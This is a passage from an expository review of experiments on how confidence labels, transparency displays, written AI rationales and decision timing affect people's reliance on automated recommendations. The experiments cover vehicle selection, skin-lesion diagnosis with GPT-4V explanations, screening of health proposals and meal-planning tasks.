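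The labels made no significant difference overall to accuracy, decision time, workload, trust or perceived usability. The students who saw them had a hit rate of 89% and a correct rejection rate of 72%, compared with 88% and 73% for the others. However, their results for each label show that they did not ignore the labels.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 91% |
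| Correct rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.47 | 4.18 |

With the higher label, students accepted more recommendations, both right and wrong, and made correct decisions faster. Neither label helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Since each label appeared on half of the missions, the two labels' effects roughly cancelled out. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest testing a version in which the lower label is rare.

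Signal detection theory can show whether the shifts were the right size. If every mistake costs the same and a share *p* of recommendations is right, the criterion that gives the most right decisions is

*c** = (1/*d′*) × ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*].

For the "somewhat confident" recommendations, this is −0.22, almost exactly the students' value. For the "highly confident" ones, it is −1.22, much lower than the students' −0.53. The students were right on about 88% of the "highly confident" missions and would have been right on 90% if they had accepted every recommendation.

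By this standard, they should have trusted the higher label more. They would then have made one or two more right decisions per hundred missions, but they would have rejected only about 37% of the wrong advice labeled highly confident, instead of 64%. That would be worse for a supervisor whose job is to catch rare and serious errors. More trust scores better under the formula only because a needless rejection counts as just as bad as an accepted error.

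Labels and reasons did not combine as hoped. When the Recommender was only "somewhat confident", students rejected 74% of its wrong recommendations with low transparency and 75% with high transparency. The reasons raised the hit rate by six points without labels and by four with them, a borderline sign that the two features overlapped. Among students with labels, the higher confidence label reduced workload slightly more when the reasons were detailed.

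The pilots with the icing aid had benefited from its confidence display. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it did well. The students could not simply reject every "somewhat confident" recommendation. They had to work out which ones were bad, and the label did not help them do that.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that also separated confidence from reasons. Participants predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but seeing explanations of individual predictions did not. Yet the better-calibrated trust did not make their decisions more accurate. The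 researchers point out that accuracy may also depend on whether people know something that the AI doesn't. If both find the same cases hard, a low confidence figure leads the person to rely on her own judgement where it is no better than the AI's.

In both experiments, showing confidence figures affected when people relied on the AI but did not necessarily improve the result. The findings on reasons differed, but the experiments used different kinds of reasons. The bars in the vehicle task showed sums that a student could check against the map. An explanation of an income prediction shows which facts affected the prediction and by how much, but gives the reader no way to check whether those facts should have affected it.

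### Advice of differing reliability

The Recommender in that experiment had a fixed accuracy of 75%. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied its reliability between groups. Each of their 193 participants did 120 missions with a Recommender that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of them. It counted as reliable on a mission only if both the recommendation and the information behind it were right. Half of each group saw bars with the Recommender's final scores, and the other half also saw how it had reached them.

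The participants had to choose a vehicle and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. To score a hit, they had to accept a right recommendation and judge the information correctly. This is stricter than the usual definition of a hit, because someone who accepts the right plan without noticing a harmless mistake gets no credit.

Showing the working raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It helped most when the system was unreliable. Participants who saw only the final scores had fewer hits with the unreliable system, presumably because they had come to distrust good advice as well as bad. Among those who saw the working, reliability made no significant difference to hits, because they could judge each recommendation on its merits instead of relying on the system's record.

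Seeing the system's working did not stop people from trusting a reliable system too much. Participants who saw it correctly rejected wrong advice 76% of the time with the unreliable system and 65% of the time with the reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues think participants examined the details less closely once the system had proved mostly right, but the study did not measure where people looked.

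This drop is less certain than the gain in hits. It was significant in a planned comparison, but the overall analysis did not show that transparency changed the effect of reliability. Each person using the reliable system saw at most 12 wrong recommendations, so missing one changed that person's rate by more than eight percentage points. The direction of the result still matters in practice because a hospital or an airline is unlikely to buy a system that is wrong a third of the time.

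### The same information without a recommendation

People might examine information more carefully if it came without a recommendation, which is the idea behind the "evaluative" systems that Fok and Weld describe. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this idea with 142 students. One group saw no information from the system beyond the map and weights, a second saw its final scores, and a third also saw the calculations behind them. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and the recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

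There was some evidence that students who saw the system's scores paid closer attention when they got no recommendation. They correctly judged whether the scores were accurate in 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than one mission in a block of 60.

It did not lead to better choices. Students picked the right vehicle 89% of the time with a recommendation and 85% without. Among those who had a recommendation, students who also saw the system's information did better, choosing correctly 91% of the time. Without a recommendation, students who saw the information were right 86% of the time, which was not significantly different from those working from the map alone, but they took longer and reported a higher workload.

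Like the drop in correct rejections, this pattern comes from planned comparisons. The overall test did not find that information helped significantly more with a recommendation than without one. The safer conclusion is that removing the recommendation brought no benefit. That may not hold for other kinds of decisions. In this task a sum determines the best vehicle, so a system that does the sum saves people work. A physician weighing a diagnosis has no sum to check and may gain more from seeing the evidence before an answer.

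The students also made correct decisions faster when they saw the working (15.7 seconds) than when they saw only the final scores (19.9 seconds). With only the final scores, a reader has to find out why a score looks wrong, while the working shows the missing symbol or wrong amount directly. More information can therefore take less time to use if it shows a step the reader would otherwise have to reconstruct.

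### Letting operators choose how much to see

A second way to encourage closer reading is to let people ask for the details, since someone who requests an explanation presumably wants to read it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave students blocks of missions with low transparency, high transparency or a choice between the two. The Recommender was right 80% of the time.

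In the first experiment, 73 students previewed each mission for six seconds and rated its difficulty. In missions where they could then choose a version, they picked high transparency 39% of the time. In the second experiment, 88 students started with low transparency and could click for more at any point, which they did in 43% of missions. Students differed a lot, with 21 of the 88 never asking for the details and 12 asking every time.

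Students in the first experiment sensibly tended to ask for the details on harder missions, but a mission's risk hardly affected their choices. They had given the missions on which they asked for the details an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. They asked for the details in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, even though the screen showed which missions were high-risk and a mistake on those lost them more of their bonus.

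Being able to choose did not make the students more accurate than always having either version. In the first experiment, the hit rate was 88% with low transparency, 92% with high transparency and 91% with a choice, and the correct rejection rates did not differ significantly. Students also rated the workload higher when they had to choose. People may be poor judges of when they need an explanation, because they have no reason to ask for one if they haven't noticed that a recommendation is wrong.

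The lack of any effect of risk is puzzling because the same group had found one before, with a similar task and the same kind of bonus. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), students checked the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations when the stakes were higher. Raising the consequences of a mistake, rather than displaying reasons, is one of the few changes in this line of work that helped people catch errors.

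Unlike the group's earlier work, neither of the 2025 experiments on choice found a significant overall gain in *d′* from high transparency. In the first, the preview may have weakened the effect, and students switched between the two versions from one mission to the next. In the second, the gain appeared only in the last of the three blocks, which suggests people need practice to use the charts well.

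Tatasciore and colleagues therefore pooled six of the group's experiments, including the two disappointing ones. On average, high transparency improved *d′*, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It also made people more inclined to agree with recommendations. The gain in *d′* came from higher hit rates, and the correct rejection rate did not improve significantly. More transparency lowered both the correct rejection rate and *d′* in at least one related experiment, a 2021 study of vehicle management by Bhaskara and colleagues that the group cites.

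An average benefit may also not apply to everyone. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only for participants with good attention control, the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. Fatigue and interruptions might similarly prevent a trained operator from benefiting, though the study did not test the same people in different states.

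### What the reviews conclude

Researchers have studied automation transparency well beyond this one task, and reviewers have reached different conclusions about it. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, published since 2000, that met their criteria. Across these experiments, transparency tended to improve performance and situation awareness, mostly without adding workload.

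In six of the 17 experiments, participants responded to an automated system's proposals. In three of these, people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones when the system gave more information, and in another it had no effect on either. Extra information can therefore help people catch more errors, although it did not in the vehicle task. However, in one of the six, airline pilots acting as ground operators had to find landing sites for diverted aircraft, and they checked the proposed plans less when the system gave more information about them.

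Tatasciore and colleagues cite *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) among the reviews that link transparency to more accurate use of automation without increasing time or workload.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less positive than the narrative reviews, which she considers inadequate. In one statistical analysis, she combined ten studies of task performance but could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average across comparable studies.

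These findings conflict less than they seem to. Van de Merwe and colleagues listed which experiments found an improvement but did not calculate an average effect, because many papers reported too few statistics. Their list does not show how large the benefits are, and the experiments ranged from 10 to 176 participants. Rajabiyazdi's result does not show that transparency has no effect, because an average can be too uncertain to support a conclusion when the displays work well in some settings and badly in others.

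*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator. They tested the principle that operators should be able to see directly what the automation is doing, and they show that the effects of doing this can depend greatly on the setting. In the first two experiments, as van de Merwe and colleagues summarise them, the automation controlled individual components, and its activity was displayed next to those components or announced aloud. Operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload.

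In the third experiment, a single automated agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens showed some operators what it was doing and had done, to help them supervise it. Operators with these screens detected fewer problems and checked the plant's state less often than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the screens drew attention away from the plant's instruments, which would have shown operators when to step in, and that operators could not keep up with both.

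The vehicle experiments are more consistent than this wider literature, partly because they come from one group using much the same screen. They are good evidence about that screen but less useful to a designer with a different task. An average from either kind of review would poorly predict how a particular display will perform.

### Students, two options and frequent errors

Nearly all participants in the vehicle experiments were students who had learned the task that day. Twelve of the 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues also used people without expertise in the field. Experts might catch more errors because they know things that are not on the screen, or fewer because they are used to the system being right. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies with experts in more realistic tasks have generally found benefits from transparency. But those experts were often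 supervising a system as it ran and stepping in when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one proposal at a time.

With only two vehicles to choose from, operators who rejected a wrong recommendation were left with the right answer. The correct rejection rates of around 70% therefore probably overstate how often a supervisor with many options would reach the right decision after bad advice.

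The vehicle task also contained only errors that a careful student could find, because each one concerned a condition marked on the map. Real systems can also fail because nobody entered a fact, such as a patient's allergy, and comparing the rationale with the rest of the screen would not reveal that kind of error.

Errors were also frequent. In the 2024 experiment, each student saw 50 wrong recommendations in about two hours and found out about each one right after deciding. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, the same session would contain one error. Gegoff and colleagues' results suggest that people check less when errors are rarer, but even their reliable system erred in one mission out of ten. A hospital supervisor may also not find out for days, if ever, whether a recommendation was right, so she has less chance to learn which signs in the display to look for.

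## How a convincing rationale can hide an error

In the vehicle task, every mistake left a visible sign on the screen, such as a missing rain symbol, that a careful student could find. A language model's written reasons may not reveal its mistakes. The model can write a fluent justification for a wrong recommendation as easily as for a right one, and every statement in it may be true.

### Telling moles from melanomas

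In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how people respond to such reasons. The figures below come from their December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). A short tutorial had taught them the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person judged 12 photographs with the help of an image classifier. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about ten and wrong about two.

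One group saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence. A second saw a heat map, and a third saw three similar photographs. The fourth group read a few bullet points written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. It was to list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else, so it could not object to the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, so the bullet points could not be a faithful explanation. The software also picked the similar photographs only from those with the same label as the diagnosis, so if the classifier mistook a mole for a melanoma, the person saw three melanomas.

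Some participants gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but accepting every AI diagnosis would have made them right 83.3% of the time. Nearly all the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and they identified melanomas hardly any better than before.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy, all photographs | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
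|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In terms of signal detection theory, this looks like a growing inclination to agree with the AI. Because the AI was usually right, agreeing more often still helped on average. Per hundred photographs, adding written reasons to the diagnosis and confidence produced about four more right answers where the AI was right and about one more wrong answer where it was wrong. The reasons would do net harm if accepting an error were more than about four times as bad as rejecting good advice. Accepting an error could easily be that bad when the AI has missed a melanoma, but not when it has sent someone with a harmless mole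 to a doctor.

The evidence is stronger for the pattern than for any single figure. Compared with the plainest display, written reasons brought a larger gain when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong, but neither change was statistically significant by itself. The difference between the two situations was significantly larger with written reasons. The right-hand column is especially uncertain because each person saw only two wrong diagnoses.

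Three dermatologists also rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons improved people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heat maps and about 9 points more than similar photographs. Written reasons had no such advantage when the explanations were good. Lay readers apparently responded to the text whether or not it was good, which did no harm here because the diagnosis was right.

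Good explanations could also mislead. When the AI was wrong and the dermatologists had rated the explanation highly, written reasons reduced accuracy by 12 points more than heat maps did. One photograph showed a dysplastic nevus, an irregular-looking mole that is not a melanoma. The classifier called it a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half did not match the other. Xu and colleagues report that the texts rarely described signs that were absent and more often cited signs that were ambiguous or only partly present. A lay person could see the asymmetry in the photograph and feel that she had checked the diagnosis, even though she could not judge whether the asymmetry meant cancer.

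Written reasons also made it harder for lay people to know when they were wrong. When the AI had misdiagnosed a photograph, people's confidence matched their accuracy significantly less well with written reasons than with the other displays.

### Primary care physicians

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses, in order. The analysis focused on four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma. A different classifier supplied the AI's answer, which was right about 80% of the time, and GPT-4V again wrote the reasons.

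Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. The AI's answer raised these figures by an average of 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points. The next table shows estimates for each display, adjusted for differences between participants.

| What physicians saw | Gain, first diagnosis | Gain, any of three |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
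| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 |
| Similar photographs | 21.0 | 43.8 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 | 36.9 |

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the AI's prediction alone. That was true of their first diagnosis, but they did best with heat maps when any of their three diagnoses could count as correct. The eight-point gap in first-diagnosis accuracy between the prediction alone and written reasons was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that written reasons made physicians less accurate.

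When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the errors. This is plausible, but the result is weaker evidence for it than it appears. The physicians were right only about one time in nine in these cases, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a physician was misled into replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

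The physicians also often didn't follow good advice. The AI was right in about four out of five cases, but after seeing its answer, they put the right diagnosis first in only a third of cases. Their apparent resistance to errors may have come partly from a general reluctance to change their minds, which would protect them from bad advice but also make them miss much good advice.

A comparison on the same task is better evidence that expertise matters. The researchers also recruited 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They called a participant "deferential" if she was never right when the AI was wrong. Deferential participants were about 7 percentage points less common among physicians than among students, and less common among people who knew more about skin disease.

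But the definition of deference is flawed. Someone who ignored the AI and was right in one case out of ten would still miss two cases in a row 81% of the time, and so be counted as deferential. Less skilled participants are therefore more likely to be labelled deferential by accident. The researchers also report that deferential lay people had been less accurate before seeing the AI (65.8% against 72.5%), and warn that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead, but some of the difference in accuracy follows from the definition.

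Written reasons did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without the AI and 0.49 with written reasons. The benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened the match. Better-matched confidence could matter in practice even if a physician's first answer is no more accurate, because she can order a biopsy or refer the patient when she knows a diagnosis is doubtful.

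### Seeing the AI's answer first

In both experiments, other participants saw the AI's answer together with the photograph. They gave a diagnosis, then had a chance to reconsider it after the AI's answer disappeared. According to the preprint's abstract, this order led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong.

The detailed results are less decisive. Final accuracy was nearly the same in both orders, differing by half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, and neither difference was statistically significant. The evidence of harm comes from the share of participants who were deferential. When the AI's answer came first, that share was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people. Among physicians who read written reasons, it was 19 points higher, the largest increase for any display. But after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, none of these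 increases was significant, and the one for physicians with written reasons shrank to 12 points.

The 19-point figure is worth following up because it concerns the group that otherwise seemed well protected. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians read the reasons critically if they have already made a diagnosis, but may otherwise let the reasons shape what they see.

### Screening ideas for a health challenge

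A field experiment on a different kind of decision also found that written reasons increased agreement. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the proposals were real entries to a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Screeners decided whether each one was good enough to advance to the next stage.

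GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal and, when it recommended failing one, listed the criteria behind that recommendation. Screeners worked without the AI, with its recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of these three conditions.

People with AI assistance were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, and the effect was strongest for rejections. They screened better than people working alone, whether or not the AI gave a rationale. Adding the rationale made people follow the AI's recommendations even more often but did not improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that rationales led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

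In the earlier version of the paper, the extra compliance came from subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement. On these, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when its recommendation came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which a screener could settle from facts in the application. This fits the argument that a rationale helps people catch errors only if they can use it to verify the recommendation. Screeners can't look up whether an idea lacks promise, however well written the rationale is.

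Mistaken rejections are also harder to discover than mistaken approvals, because a proposal that passes the first stage is evaluated again, while a rejected one usually gets no further review. If rationales mainly make people more willing to reject proposals, later stages cannot correct the resulting errors.

Nobody knows for certain which early proposals deserve to go forward, a limitation the skin photographs do not share. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea can be hard to measure even after someone has carried it out. The experiment can therefore show that rationales increased agreement, but not whether each recommendation was right.

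### When a good argument is weak evidence

A convincing rationale tells the supervisor something only if right recommendations come with convincing rationales more often than wrong ones do. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds that the recommendation is right, after reading = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong).

Suppose a system is right five times out of six, so the odds that its recommendation is right are 5 to 1 before anyone reads the rationale. In the invented example below, one language model receives the recommendation and has to justify it. Some other rationales, such as a path drawn through a maze, often look wrong when the answer is wrong.

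| | Justification on request | Rationale that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing when the recommendation is right | 90% | 90% |
| Convincing when it is wrong | 85% | 20% |
| Chance that it is right, after a convincing rationale | 84% | 96% |
| Chance that it is right, after an unconvincing one | 77% | 38% |

A convincing justification given on request should leave the supervisor's confidence in the recommendation close to the starting figure of 83%. Both kinds of rationale look equally good when the system is right, which is most of the time. If she treats a justification given on request as though it were the other kind, she will be far too sure of the recommendation, and she can discover this only by learning which recommendations were wrong.

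GPT-4V's instructions in the skin experiments were close to the first column, since they called for reasons in favour of whatever diagnosis it was given. A designer could increase the contrast by having the language model assess the photograph before it learns the classifier's answer, or by also requesting evidence against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest showing the public similar photographs because they encourage active comparison, yet in their experiment, when the AI was wrong, lay people lost more accuracy with similar photographs than with the plainest display. Retrieving the closest photographs regardless of their label could increase the contrast here too. The system would sometimes show harmless moles next to a diagnosis of melanoma, which would give a lay person a reason to doubt it.

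### Three possible mechanisms

Researchers have proposed several ways a rationale might increase agreement, one of which is that readers take fluency for competence. Readers have to interpret a heat map or carefully compare a set of photographs, but a paragraph gives them a finished argument in an expert's tone. In the most direct measurement of this effect, Lane and colleagues found that screeners agreed more when the rationale was more persuasive and when it was consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that screeners judged quality by coherence. The dermatology results fit this account, since poor texts helped lay people about as much as good ones when the AI was right. However, Xu and colleagues did not vary the texts' fluency, and they acknowledge that their prompt may have produced an unusually confident tone.

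Another proposed mechanism is that people read the rationale instead of checking the evidence. The nurse-scheduling study found signs of this in where planners looked. The screening experiment tracked mouse movements and found that screeners who clicked more on the AI's reasons for failing a proposal on objective grounds were more likely to override the AI, especially if they also had a written rationale. This suggests that examining a rationale closely can help people find faults. But the screeners chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find grounds for their decision.

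The text may also change what people see. Someone who has read "irregular border" may then see an ambiguous edge as irregular. Xu and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. A test would require asking people to describe the mole before and after reading the text.

The remaining mechanism is a shift of responsibility. A supervisor who overrides a recommendation that came with good reasons has to defend her choice, while one who accepts it can point to those reasons if things go wrong. This could explain why agreement rises even among people who have private doubts. The dermatology study asked participants whether they trusted the AI and whether they found its explanations helpful, but it did not measure who they felt was responsible. It could not easily have done so, because the photographs came from existing collections and no patient was waiting for an answer. This mechanism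 therefore has much less support than the other two, although it may matter more in a hospital than in an online experiment.

### Expertise and format

Zewe quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, on why the groups differed. In his account, a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This explains part of the difference, but the lay people in the main results had also given their own answer before they saw the AI's, and then abandoned it. They lacked the knowledge to tell whether the signs in the text justified the diagnosis.

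The screening experiment gives a reason not to rely too heavily on expertise, because the rationales affected its 72 experts and 156 other volunteers in much the same way. However, "expert" meant a person affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer, which is a loose measure of knowledge about health ventures. A more basic difference between the tasks is that a physician can compare a claim about pityriasis rosea with what she has learned about the disease, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which unusual proposals will succeed. Experience probably protects people when it gives them something definite to check a rationale against.

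The results conflict even within medicine. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier studies outside dermatology, incorrect AI advice misled medical experts too. The physicians in their own experiment worked only from a photograph. They could not touch the skin, ask how long the rash had been there or look up the patient's history, so they lacked much of the information that a practising physician would normally use to test a diagnosis.

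The format of the text may matter too. A list of competing diagnoses with the evidence for each might affect readers quite differently from bullet points that favour one diagnosis. In radiology, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared how different formats of language-model explanation affect physicians' diagnostic accuracy, a question they describe as unresolved. The skin experiments cannot answer it because every text came from GPT-4V with nearly the same prompt. That model is also several generations old. A newer one would probably describe a photograph more accurately, but that would not solve the problem if it were still instructed to defend whatever diagnosis it received.

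### Feedback on outcomes

Explanations seem to add a modest benefit on average. Haag's 2026 meta-analysis, which pooled results from many separate experiments, found small gains over AI advice alone. A small average can result from large effects in opposite directions, as with the lay participants. Written reasons improved their overall accuracy by only about three points more than the plainest display did, but pushed them further towards the right answer on some photographs and further away from it on others.

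Feedback on outcomes may make a difference. In a separate reanalysis of earlier experiments, explanations were associated with better joint performance of person and AI only in studies where people also got such feedback. This makes sense if people have to learn how far to trust a rationale. Someone who reads a convincing rationale for a diagnosis and then finds out that the diagnosis was wrong learns that convincing rationales can accompany errors. Without feedback, people have only their impression of the text, which is usually favourable.

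The comparison is between different studies, so it doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement. The experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or explanations that were easier to check. Even with feedback after every mission, detailed reasons did not help students in the vehicle task reject more of the wrong recommendations. The lay people in the skin experiment received feedback only on two practice photographs. Only two of the 12 diagnoses that followed were wrong, so they would have had little chance to learn even if they had heard the correct answer each time.

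For a hospital, this suggests recording what happened to patients and showing supervisors the cases where a persuasive rationale accompanied a wrong recommendation. A physician who reviews ten such cases together could learn more about the system's typical errors than from months of ordinary use. But none of these studies tested such a review, and it would work only if the hospital found out which recommendations were wrong.

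### The case against explaining individual decisions

Marzyeh Ghassemi, a senior member of the dermatology team, had already argued against relying on explanations for individual patients. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), she, Oakden-Rayner and Beam accept that explanation methods can help developers understand a model's general behaviour and find faults in it. But like Rudin, they object that a physician deciding about one patient cannot tell whether the explanation for that patient is misleading. The physician also has to interpret the explanation, and may assume that the model noticed whatever she would have noticed in the highlighted part of a scan.

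They conclude that hospitals should judge a model by testing it thoroughly, including on patients from other institutions, and that regulators should not require explanations for clinical use. On this view, an explanation that reassures a physician about an individual recommendation can be worse than none, because it makes her confident without making the recommendation more likely to be right.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on the grounds that they can help a physician predict a model's output. This only partly answers the concern that a convincing rationale can hide an error, because it supports using explanations to learn how a system tends to behave, but not to judge an individual recommendation.

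A stronger reply is that testing alone is also not enough. If tests show a model is right 80% of the time, she knows how often to expect errors but not which patients they will involve. Calibrated confidence figures help, but they cannot account for a fact the model never received, such as a recent change of medication. A rationale that lists the facts the model used could reveal the omission.

The dermatology study partly supports both sides. Lay people followed plausible reasons for wrong diagnoses and were poor judges of when they had gone wrong, which is close to what Ghassemi and her co-authors feared. No explanation produced a statistically significant gain in physicians' accuracy, which also fits the 2021 argument. But physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons than without AI, even when the AI was wrong. That benefits individual patients if an unsure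 physician can seek a second opinion, and testing the model beforehand would not have provided this benefit.

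## When the recommendation and its reasons should appear

A designer can choose when a rationale appears, and the timing may matter. The dermatology study found weak evidence that physicians deferred more to written reasons if they read them before making a diagnosis. A designer can also make the supervisor think before she sees the recommendation, or show her only the evidence.

A "cognitive forcing function" is a design that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person reason about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, diagnostic "time-outs" and having to consider another hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation,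 because that takes effort, and instead decide whether to follow the advice based on their general opinion of the system.

The table describes six designs for a physician who is looking at a chest X-ray.

| Design | What happens on the screen | How it might reduce overreliance | Cost in time and acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide first | She enters a diagnosis. The AI's answer and reasons then appear, and she can change hers. | She has her own judgement to compare with the AI's. | She has to make every decision unaided before getting any help. |
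| Delay | The answer appears after 30 seconds. | She forms an idea while she waits. | She waits on easy cases too. |
| On request | A button reveals the answer and reasons. | She reads them because she wants them. | If she is confident but wrong, she may never press it. |
| For and against | She picks a possible diagnosis and sees the evidence on both sides, with no recommendation. | She compares several possibilities instead of checking one. | She has more to read and gets no answer. |
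| Question | The screen asks what else could explain the shadow. | The question directs her to a weak point. | Repeated questions can annoy her. |
| Layers | One line gives the main reason, and a click opens the rest. | She can save her reading time for doubtful cases. | She may never open the second layer. |

### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of timing AI advice with 199 online participants. The advice appeared after participants had made their own decision, after a 30-second delay, or on request. For each pictured meal, participants had to choose the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. In a quarter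 of the meals, its list left out the main source of carbohydrates, which a careful person could notice.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | AI advice and reasons shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Same as the AI's, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than participants who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show which is best.

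Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also relied less on good advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, the share of correct choices fell from about 72% to 67%.

The researchers also compared who benefited, dividing participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. Among those who scored high, the share who followed wrong advice on which ingredient to remove fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both groups found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, but only the high scorers got significantly better at choosing both the right ingredient and the right replacement. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing designs could widen the gap between people who like to think hard and people who don't. The evidence for this is mixed,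 since the two groups gained about equally on the easier task of choosing which ingredient to remove.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the high scorers trusted and liked them less than the simpler displays. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose the interface its staff preferred could therefore let more errors through. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision, but the system would have to predict which cases those are.

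Deciding first also does not stop people from abandoning a right answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six aids. In 203 cases, a person's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong. In 94 of these (46%), the person switched to a wrong answer.

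The six aids were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence figures, a request to estimate one's own confidence and the AI's, questions from the AI, and a chart of past performance. Confidence figures improved accuracy, but the questions and the request for estimates had no significant effect on it. The paper is inconsistent about the other three. According to its abstract, text explanations and performance charts also improved accuracy, but in its detailed results, visual explanations improved accuracy and the effect of the charts was borderline. Each aid had only 18 users, so the study is weak evidence for choosing between them. The study also did not test asking a question instead of giving an answer, because participants had already seen the AI's suggestion when the questions appeared.

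### Making the check worth the effort

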